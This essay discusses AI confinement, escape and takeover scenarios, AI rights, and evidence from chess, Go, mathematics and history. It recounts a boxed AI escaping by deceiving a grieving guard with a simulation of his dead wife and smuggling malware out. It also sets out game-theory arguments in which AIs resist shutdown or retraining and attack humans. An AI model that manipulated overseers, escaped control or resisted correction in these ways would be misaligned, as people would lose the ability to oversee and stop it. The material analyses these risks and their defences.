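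The example works because the children are incompetent and the need is urgent. If they were fifteen-year-olds with a full pantry, you might stay in the cell and argue. It also depends on the phrase "as fast as possible". An AI whose goal included letting people make their own decisions, even slowly and badly, would have less reason to escape. Its designers would then have to specify how much slowness and how many bad decisions it should tolerate, and it isn't obvious that a prisoner who lets children starve out of respect for their choices is better than one who escapes.

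The children's position is more uncomfortable than yours. You know that you mean well, but they can't check, because a cruel prisoner would ask for the same key and give the same reasons.

In one version of the escape, Prometheus works out from typing speeds and spelling mistakes that the Omega on the night shift is Steve, whose wife has recently died. Prometheus has a copy of much of the internet, including her videos and writing, and one night it uses them to simulate her on his screen. The simulation begs Steve to turn on the camera, then to bring in her old laptop so that she can recover her memories. The laptop isn't connected to anything, and the building blocks wireless signals. But its software hasn't been updated since she died, so Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides a program there. Steve takes the laptop home, where the program gets into a neighbour's wireless network.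 Before Steve has finished watching a video message from his simulated wife, Prometheus is on computers around the world.

A second guard might have stopped Steve. In another version, though, Prometheus needs no guard's help, because it hides the attack in one of the films the Omegas sell, which had seemed the safe choice of product.

### Three ways to make captivity acceptable

If Prometheus is conscious, confinement could also be cruel. Tegmark points out that boxing an AI could equally be called solitary confinement. He says slave owners have always justified slavery, usually by claiming that slaves are inferior or better off enslaved, and that people make both claims about animals today. He doesn't think this settles the question for machines, which may be much less like us than other mammals are. He considers three ways to build an AI that people could confine with a clearer conscience.

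The AI researcher Jeff Hawkins expects the first superhuman machines to lack emotions simply because they will be cheaper to build that way. Such an AI might help its owners with no more feeling than the computer Deep Blue had when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Or designers could make it enjoy its work. But Tegmark suggests that any highly intelligent system with a goal may have to represent that goal as preferences, and that having preferences may be enough to give its existence value and meaning. Removing emotions would not make the AI safer either, since the prisoner in the kindergarten could plan an escape calmly.

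**No consciousness.** People could build only "zombies", systems that process information but experience nothing. This would remove the moral problem, but nobody knows how to do it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists some of the competing theories of consciousness: it depends on how information flows through a mind, on quantum effects in living brains, or on a body's relation to the world, or else it is an illusion. A ban on conscious AI that relied on the wrong theory could fill the world with machines that suffer while their owners believe they are zombies. Tegmark worries that a zombie could escape, kill everyone and spread through space, leaving a universe with nobody to experience anything, which he considers arguably the worst outcome imaginable.

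**A rich inner life.** The AI could do a modest amount of work for people and spend the rest of its computing power in a virtual world of its own. This is the only one of the three that offers a conscious AI something it might value. But a better virtual world needs more computers, which are outside the box, so a kinder arrangement gives the AI more to gain by escaping.

The safest option would be an AI that likes to obey. It would avoid Wiener's objection to clever slaves and remove most of the motive to break out in the kindergarten example. Philosophers disagree about whether making such an AI would be right.

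### Servants who want to serve

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended machine servants in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She used "slaves" to mean things people own, and later regretted the word because of its human history. She argued that people decide what robots are and what they want, so people can and should avoid building robots they would owe anything to. She also argued that treating a robot as a person harms actual people, because it takes time and affection away from them and lets manufacturers and owners blame the machine for what it does.

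This argument is strong for a household robot, whose makers can leave out whatever might give it moral claims, but weaker for a superintelligence. If consciousness turned out to come with general intelligence, the makers couldn't leave it out and keep the abilities they wanted. They also might not know whether they had built something conscious. Bryson could fairly answer that they then shouldn't build it, but that would rule out the enslaved god scenario.

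Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza start from the opposite case. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they argued that an AI with the same psychological and social characteristics as a person would deserve the same moral consideration, whatever it was made of. Its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their children, because they had created and shaped it. In a later paper on designing AI with self-respect and freedom, they discussed a conscious space probe that is built to want to die by flying into the Sun for science, and is delighted to do so. They thought its delight didn't make this acceptable, and that designers should give such a being a proper sense of its own worth and room to reconsider the values they gave it.

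Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), arguing that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy. On this view, the AI's consent can't excuse the arrangement, because the people who benefit from that consent also designed the AI to give it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen had defended the other side in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). People don't choose their basic desires either. They get them from evolution and their parents, and nobody thinks a person who loves gardening is a victim for that reason. A robot that enjoys laundry gets to do what it enjoys, and with different desires it would arguably have been a different robot. Presumably the difference is that parents don't usually design a child's desires for their own convenience, and that the child can outgrow them. The dispute is probably mainly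 about how much this difference matters, and I doubt that more facts about AI would settle it.

In the enslaved god scenario, the ethical advice conflicts with the safety advice. Under Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposals, a conscious AI would be treated better but would be a much less reliable servant, because it would be free to reconsider its values. That is the freedom controllers would least want a superintelligence to have.

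In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have the kind of agency that matters morally, though they did not claim that any already were or did. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. This gives the models very little freedom, because the company still decides everything else that happens to them.

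### A game in which both sides should attack

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, want to give AIs legal rights for the sake of human safety. They think arguments about suffering are the wrong place to start, and their own argument would apply even to a machine that felt nothing.

Their starting point is that today's law treats an AI as property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Police, courts and eventually armies would side with the owner, so the AI has a reason to fear people in general. Replacing the AI therefore puts everyone at risk for the benefit of the company that owns it.

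Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack or leave the other alone. An attack aims to remove the other side's power permanently, since a partial attack would invite retaliation. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or keeping it under total control, so Tegmark's controllers count as attacking Prometheus from the day they switch it on.

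In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. So attacking is better for the AIs whatever humans do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so attacking is also better for humans. Both sides end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both of them dislike.

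Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help. They already expect people to shut them down, and a court can't do anything worse to them than that.

### Why kindness alone might not work

Suppose the law gives AIs some basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted, but still lets owners work them as hard as they like. Humans can then exploit the AIs or leave them alone, and the AIs can obey or attack.

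| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploiting the AIs is now better for humans whatever the AIs do, so the AIs obey, which gets them 1,500 instead of the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. This stable result is very close to Tegmark's enslaved god. Salib and Goldstein point out that people in this game are safe only while they exploit the AIs. If people left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better by attacking, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

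It is also fragile. The protection moves 1,500 of what humans would have gained from a one-sided attack to the AIs. For obedience to be stable, the AIs have to receive more than 1,000, or they would rather fight. Humans have to keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if it is worth 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of protection can make obedience stable.

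The AIs also have to believe that the protection will last. Humans give something up to protect AIs, so they are always tempted to take the protection back. If AIs are getting stronger, humans have a reason to strike while they still can, as a declining country may strike a rising one.

### Trade

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, even though they have no feelings. Under such a contract, an AI might give people a vaccine in return for some computing time to pursue its own goal.

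A single contract not to fight would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce small contracts, such as when a customer takes a vaccine and doesn't pay. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But trades can go on indefinitely, and an attack happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001.

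They support this with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of studies of countries found that about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the opposite. These results are encouraging, but the groups needed each other and were roughly equally clever. Trade also did not prevent Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners, from going to war in 1914.

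The model has several weaknesses, including some in its arithmetic. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better however long the trade could continue. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a week, that is about 3% a year, which has to cover both ordinary impatience and the chance that the arrangement collapses. Bigger trades would allow a bigger discount, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has.

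Peace also isn't guaranteed when trade is worth more than conquest. If the other side is going to attack, trading still gets you nothing and attacking gets you 1,000. Mutual attack therefore remains a stable outcome, and each side needs enough confidence in the other. Let *q* be the chance that humans attack, and suppose that peaceful trade would be worth 6,000 in total. The AIs should trade if

$$6000(1-q) > 1000q + 5000(1-q)$$

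which means that *q* has to be less than a half. If trade were worth only 5,001, *q* would have to be less than about one in a thousand. Rights could make peace the better of two stable outcomes, which is worth a lot, but somebody still has to create the trust.

The value of conquest may not stay at 5,000 either. If trade makes the world much richer, there is more to seize.

### What people would have to sell

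All this assumes that people have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour became worthless, their case would fail once AIs had bought the resources they needed. Their main reason for hope is *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or clean 10 rooms in an hour, and a person can write one program or clean two rooms. In the time each takes to clean a room, the AI could write 10 programs and the person could write half of one. Although the AI cleans faster, it does better to write programs and trade them for cleaning. If it gives the person two programs per room, it ends up eight programs ahead and the person ends up one and a half ahead.

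The example is correct, but it assumes that the AI's time is scarce, and an AI that can easily copy itself onto another computer may have plenty. Even if its time is scarce, the wage may be too low for the person to live on. The example also compares trading only with not trading. A conqueror could instead take the person's house and land, so an AI that would gain from hiring people could gain more from replacing them.

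Salib and Goldstein restrict their argument to AIs of "moderate power", a wide range around human ability in which attacking people would be a real gamble. An AI strong enough to win reliably might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them. They add that even a superintelligence might not be in that position if people remained useful to it. But a superintelligence that can win is the most important case for the enslaved god scenario, and the game barely applies to it.

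Rights could also help an AI become that strong. An AI that can own computers, hire staff and take its former owner to court isn't effectively confined. If its business went well, it would buy more computers, and it might become too strong for peace to be its best choice. Salib and Goldstein think trade gives both sides more to lose from a fight, which is true while the balance of power lasts.

The result might look like Tegmark's libertarian utopia, where property rights keep the peace. Tegmark describes how people could lose that world without any violence or broken contracts. Land is the only thing people own that the machines want. The machines are very persuasive and can offer a life of luxury, or treatment for a sick child, in exchange for a little of it. People sell, live comfortably and have fewer children. He thinks falling birth rates alone could drive humanity extinct within a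 few thousand years.

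## From 2017: the conqueror whose methods people would not understand

In the conqueror scenario, Tegmark expects humanity to die by a method it wouldn't understand, "at least not until it was too late". Nobody can test that directly, but some of the many smaller contests between unequal opponents are relevant.

Tegmark adds a few motives to Bostrom's two. An AI with nothing against people might still object to their keeping thousands of hydrogen bombs on alert when repeated mishaps could set them off. It might disapprove of how they run the planet, because they are causing a mass extinction. Its reasons might also be too complicated for anyone to understand, although the simpler ones would be enough for the argument.

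### Elephants, ivory and bullets

To explain the method, Tegmark imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the recently evolved humans might one day kill their entire species. The elephants see no motive, because they don't threaten humans. They would never guess that people would smuggle tusks around the world and carve them into status symbols, when plastic is cheaper and works better. They also see no means, because humans are smaller and weaker. They would not guess that people would take away their habitats, poison their drinking water and fire metal at their heads faster than sound.

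Tegmark writes that humans have driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct and killed most of the elephants in the other three. He thinks it would be fairly quick and easy to kill the rest if all governments worked together. He says a large enough gap in intelligence produces "not a battle but a slaughter", and he calls the *Terminator* films unrealistic because the machines in them aren't much smarter than the people who beat them.

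The comparison shows that a victim's failure to think of a method is poor evidence that no method exists, but it is less informative about speed. Humans had brains much like ours 100,000 years ago but took nearly all the time since then to invent guns. An elephant that watched them for the first 99,000 years would have seen spears, fire and pits, which are not very mysterious. Researchers also still disagree about how many of the extinct species died from hunting and how many from changes in climate.

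The surviving elephants are also a problem for the analogy. They owe their lives partly to game wardens and a ban on international ivory trade, which an elephant would find as hard to imagine as a rifle. A much more intelligent species can evidently help a less intelligent one in ways it doesn't understand, as Tegmark's protector god does.

Some people are so angry at how humans treat each other and other animals that they would welcome a more deserving replacement. Tegmark replies that a civilisation isn't better just because it is more powerful, and that the winner's goals might be "pathetically banal". Programs that compete in computer tournaments of losing chess, where each side tries to lose, are about as smart as ordinary chess programs. In his version of Moravec's story, the radio message that destroys humanity began as a sick joke, and the civilisation that made it died out long ago.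 The last humans never found out the message's purpose, though they could easily have understood it.

### Three ways to miss an attack

People can fail to understand an attack in at least three ways, and each calls for different precautions.

A *surprise move* follows known rules. In chess, both players know how the pieces move, and a grandmaster who falls into a trap can usually explain it a minute later. The grandmaster had all the information needed to find the move but didn't look far enough ahead.

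*Unknown science* is harder to deal with. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considers people in the eleventh century who want a cooler house. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, however long they studied it, because they don't know the facts that explain why it works. He calls an agent *strongly uncontainable* if it can win with options that its opponents couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even if they saw them in advance.

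An *unnoticed attack* may use only methods that people already understand. The computer worm Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The engineers understood centrifuges but didn't know that somebody was attacking them. As in Wiener's problem with the off switch, the operators didn't know when to press it, but here the attacker had deliberately kept them from knowing.

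In Tegmark's example, the bullets depend on science that elephants don't know. Elephants also would not recognize the loss of their habitat as an attack, because an elephant that finds a field where a forest used to be has no particular reason to suspect an enemy.

The line between surprise moves and unknown science is blurry. Air followed the same laws in the eleventh century as it does now. Physicists today know the laws of everyday matter very well, but they don't know everything those laws allow, just as a chess player can know all the rules without knowing everything they allow. An AI might therefore build something baffling without discovering any new law. It would probably still have to test it, and people might notice the tests.

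Tegmark's claim is more modest than Conn's summary, which leaves out his qualification that people might understand the method once it was too late. The scenario would still fit if people could work out exactly what was killing them, but only a week after their last chance to stop it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer, when he tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account and then explains what people can still predict about a smarter agent.

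If you could predict every move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. So its programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a better player than themselves. But they still knew that it would try to win. As a chess program improves, its programmers become more confident that it will win, even though they are less able to predict its moves.

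In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive. Similarly, a bad chess player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but can still make the testable prediction that Kasparov will win their game.

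Arbital shows where the extra knowledge comes from by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible next moves. You therefore give each move the same probability for both programs. But if RandomBlue plays a move you gave a 1% chance, the move is probably a blunder, whereas if Deep Blue plays it, it probably has a strength you missed. The difference comes from a belief about the player that isn't in your list of move probabilities.

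This sort of prediction depends on knowing the player's goal and what the contest is, and on having evidence that the player is good at it. For example, you know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can drive, and knows the way.

A conflict between a superintelligence and humanity would not meet these conditions well. Nobody knows the superintelligence's final goal, though instrumental convergence partly makes up for that. Arbital makes a similar point about alien machinery. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. The contest also has no agreed rules or starting position, and there is no record of results because no superintelligence has ever fought humanity. People were sure that Deep Blue would beat an amateur because they had seen it play. Confidence that a superintelligence would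 beat humanity needs other evidence, such as how far intelligence makes up for a bad starting position in real contests.

### Games that intelligence can't win

In some contests, greater intelligence doesn't help. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who picks at random loses a third of the time on average, however intelligent the opponent is. The best chess program in the world, if it has only a king against a king and queen, will lose to a beginner who has learned the standard checkmate.

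Prediction has limits too. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of pinball. Each time the ball bounces off a disk, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, to more than two centimetres. That is about the size of the disks, so nobody can predict the thirteenth bounce. A superintelligence that measured the ball's position five times more precisely could predict only one more bounce.

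A plan that has to unfold over months without correction would run into the same difficulty, particularly if it depended on how millions of people reacted. But an AI that could keep watching and adjusting would need far less foresight than one that had to get everything right in advance. Similarly, a good pinball player only has to predict the next second of the ball's path before using the flippers again.

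Yudkowsky also points out that noughts and crosses is a simple game only if both players stick to the game. A person who knew everything about it could still lose to a clever enough machine, which might use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the person.

### Chess against an engine without its queen

Strong chess programs have beaten the best humans for so long that we learn little from an even game. Handicap games are more informative because they show how much skill makes up for a given disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers have trained versions of it that start without a knight, a rook or the queen, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on computers at home.

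In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, planned to play three games against the version without a knight. He won the first, lost the next two, and kept playing in the hope of a second win, but stopped after 16 games without one. In a forum thread by Guier (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman reported that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4% in 80 games and winning none. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, had lost 8.5–0.5 that January.

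| Engine starts without | Human side | Time for each player | Human wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical (slow) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9 | 11 | 39 |
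| A rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| The queen | Online players rated over 3000 | 1 minute | 58 | 50 | 338 |

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains that the engine wins partly by playing objectively bad moves. The best move against a perfect opponent would often lead to a simple position in which the missing piece decides the game. So the engine avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. A small mistake is usually enough. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that no player beat the engine with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

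Time matters nearly as much as material. The Jerusalem players were much weaker than the world's top 50 but got slightly better results at the same handicap, because they had 90 minutes instead of three. Kaufman estimates the difference between fast and slow play in such games at about 600 rating points, roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six of his ten games at the three-minute pace and none of his other four. Benjamin, playing slowly, won his match. But according to Blass's thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he won only the first two games, and after the third Kaufman gave the engine about a second and a half per move instead of one.

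Even experts had trouble predicting results when the handicap changed. After losing at knight odds, Nakamura still thought he would win easily if the engine gave up a rook. Kaufman, who had seen how other grandmasters did in very similar games, expected an even match. The engine won 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Both men underestimated the engine, even though they knew the rules and the player.

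With a big enough head start, the very best players can still beat an engine. In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat an engine that gave up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, after losing the first day.

Pablo Restrepo, an amateur from Colombia and a much weaker player, found another approach. He played 14 games against the engine, which started without a rook, and wrote about them in Kaufman's thread. In several he blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth between two squares, in one case for more than a hundred moves, while the engine tried to break through. He could do this without understanding what the engine was planning. He lost nine games and drew five, for a score of 2.5, compared with Nakamura's 4.5.

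The chess results support Tegmark up to a point. Intelligence can overcome a material disadvantage that looks decisive, especially when the weaker player has no time to think. However, the handicap engines had played over a million practice games against people by December 2025, whereas a conqueror would get one real attempt. It could practise in simulations, but they wouldn't match the world as exactly as a simulated chessboard matches a real one.

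### Weak programs that beat Go champions

In the board game Go, a weak player has repeatedly beaten a superhuman one. Players place stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the program itself.

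It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounding the ring. KataGo somehow failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. People could understand and copy this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Several of the same researchers later tried to fix the weakness, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on examples of the trick, ran repeated rounds in which attacker and defender learned from each other, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, which usually found another version of the same trick.

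An AI can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a person can exploit, and a superintelligence might have such weaknesses too. Relying on this would be unwise, because the researchers found KataGo's weakness by having their program play it an enormous number of times, and KataGo couldn't object, learn from its defeats or retaliate. The defenders of the world may also have weaknesses. Yudkowsky noted that an AI could be unpredictable while being less competent than people, if it searched among possibilities that they tend to neglect. Such an attacker would need only one good trick, and wouldn't have to be a superintelligence to find it.

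### Understanding a machine's ideas afterwards

The Go trick that Pelrine learned from a machine's games was simple. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people subtler ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They searched its neural network for patterns associated with particular plans, and kept only those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

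Four people is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. A bigger limitation is that the researchers threw out patterns their test network couldn't learn, so the study doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's ideas a human could pick up. It does show that people could learn some ideas no human had taught the program, once someone pointed them out.

The mathematics of 2026 provides a harder test. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 AI results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is that, given a large set of simple equations of which 99% could be true at once, even finding values that make 1% of them true is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Software called Lean had checked the proof. But Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day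 after the release, that it appeared almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She had always believed it was true, but the method of proof surprised her. The paper relied on a code (a way of spreading information over many symbols) different from the ones people had been trying, which she called "some alien craziness". She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Other experts had heard that a proof was coming. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own before it arrived.

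The incomprehension didn't last. By the end of October, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with GPT-6 Astra's help, alongside Subhash Khot, who had made the conjecture, and several other colleagues. She gave two talks on it that week and a three-hour public lecture on 4 November. According to Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, her lecture explained exactly where the older approaches had got stuck and how the new code avoided the problem. He also reports that when another AI proved one of his own conjectures, human experts had gone over the proof and written a clear explanation by the time he announced it. People have also built on such work. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes a counterexample that mathematicians constructed almost entirely themselves, inspired by an earlier AI result.

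This evidence only partly supports the conqueror scenario. An AI found a method that specialists had missed for years, and at first they couldn't follow it even when it was written out in full. But about three weeks later some of them could, which counts against the idea that such a method must stay beyond human understanding, as a rifle is beyond an elephant's. Tegmark's more modest claim still holds, because three weeks is a long time in an emergency. Victims of an attack would also be worse off than the mathematicians, who had the full text, could ask an AI for help, and had nobody trying to mislead them.

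The proofs also suggest that people can sometimes trust a result before they understand it. That would help the controllers of an enslaved god, who would otherwise have to reject everything they couldn't follow. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and a person still has to check that the statement is the one everybody cares about. Johan Commelin, who directs a library of formal proofs, told Quanta Magazine for *Transformation* that some of OpenAI's formal statements appeared weaker than the claims in the papers. An expert can compare a formal statement about an equation with the original claim, but harm to people still has no formal definition to use in such a comparison.

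### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Chess, Go and mathematics leave out armies, alliances and geography. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, turned to history for evidence in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued that a small group can occasionally take over a large region very quickly, with only moderately better technology and cunning and little knowledge of the place. He warned readers that he wasn't a historian.

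Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, while an Inca army of perhaps 80,000 was camped nearby. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with forces of one or two thousand, which gave Portugal control of important trade routes.

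These numbers are a little misleading. By the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had around 1,000 Spaniards and between tens of thousands and 200,000 local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), therefore describe the conquest as largely a war among the peoples of Mexico, in which the Spaniards joined one side.

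Disease also greatly helped the Spanish. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs, including the emperor who succeeded Moctezuma. It had probably killed Atahualpa's father too, which led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Afonso's campaigns are a useful comparison because disease gave the Portuguese no such advantage in Asia. But he mostly took ports that ships could supply and defend, not an inland empire.

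The sample also consists of three famous successes. They show that such conquests are possible, as Kokotajlo claimed, but are weak evidence of how often they work. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led his own expedition to Florida in 1528. About 300 men marched inland, and four survivors eventually reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

The conquistadors were also no more intelligent than the people they conquered, and they didn't set out to kill everyone, because they wanted the labour. If anything, the first point helps Kokotajlo's case, since a superintelligence would have an advantage the conquistadors lacked. But the conquistadors had bodies, weapons and a kingdom across the sea that could send reinforcements, all of which an AI on a rented computer would first have to acquire.

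The conquered peoples understood most of what was done to them. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in a town square and ambushed him there, a surprise that anybody could explain afterwards. Horses and steel were new, but the people who faced them learned fast, and in 1536 Inca forces destroyed columns of Spanish soldiers by rolling boulders onto them in mountain passes. Only smallpox was beyond their science, and the Spaniards didn't understand it either. The Tlaxcalans are probably the most worrying example. They understood every battle they fought and had good reasons for fighting, but they didn't foresee that the Spanish, whom they were helping, would end up ruling them as well. A chess player facing Deep Blue is in the opposite position, able to foresee the result but not the moves.

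### A threat that nobody can describe

A sceptic might fairly complain that the conqueror argument isn't worth much because it fits every possible observation. If someone shows that a proposed method of killing everyone wouldn't work, the argument's defenders can reply that a superintelligence would find a better one. If nobody can propose a method, they can say we should expect that when the attacker is smarter than we are.

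The usual reply is that the claim is about the outcome, and people can reasonably predict that Kasparov will win without knowing his moves. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which "atomic bombs" destroy cities. Nobody then knew how to build one, and as late as 1933 the leading physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Anyone who waited for a workable design before taking the danger seriously would not have done so until shortly before Hiroshima.

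That is a good reply to someone who says the threat is impossible. It isn't a reason to ignore failed attempts to describe a method. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could find some way to kill everyone with the resources available to it. You also think that, if such a way exists, a team of experts would have a 60% chance of finding it. They search and find nothing. Your estimate should fall from 50% to about 29%:

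$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

If you think the experts would have had only a 5% chance of finding it, your estimate falls to about 49%, so their failure is very weak evidence. Someone who says the method would be unimaginable is in effect choosing the 5%. That figure may be right, but it is a claim about the limits of human imagination, and the evidence from chess and mathematics is relevant to it. To be consistent, anyone who would treat a convincing scenario as strong evidence of the danger also has to count a failed search as at least slight evidence against it.

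Parts of the argument can be tested safely, but the full test, in which a superintelligence tries to beat everyone, cannot, because nobody would survive a positive result. Researchers can measure how large a handicap a stronger player can overcome, how this changes when the weaker side gets more time, and how long experts take to understand a machine's new idea. They can also have AIs attack simulated companies or power grids and see whether the defenders notice. The slaughter in Tegmark's scenario would look less likely if more capable systems stopped doing better in such tests as the contests became messier and more realistic, and more likely if they kept winning from worse positions.

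### Defences that don't depend on the method

People who don't know how an attack would come can still prepare for it, although many ordinary precautions are no use to them.

| Defence | Do people need to know the method? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against one particular weapon | Yes | The AI uses something else |
| Fixing a known fault in software | Yes | The AI finds another fault |
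| Watching for unexplained harm of any sort | Only roughly | The harm appears too late, or the AI controls the instruments |
| Keeping the AI away from laboratories, factories and money | Only roughly | It persuades or pays people to act for it |
| Forcing it to act slowly | No | A rival removes the limit |
| Switching it off when something is wrong | No | Nobody notices in time, or copies are running elsewhere |
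| Not building it | No | Somebody else does |

The chess results favour defences that preserve a large head start and plenty of time to think. Restricting what an AI owns is like keeping the extra queen, and slowing it down is like playing for 90 minutes instead of three. Neither defence requires anyone to guess the AI's plan. Both work best before the AI has gained much power, because they reduce what it can do overall rather than block one particular method.

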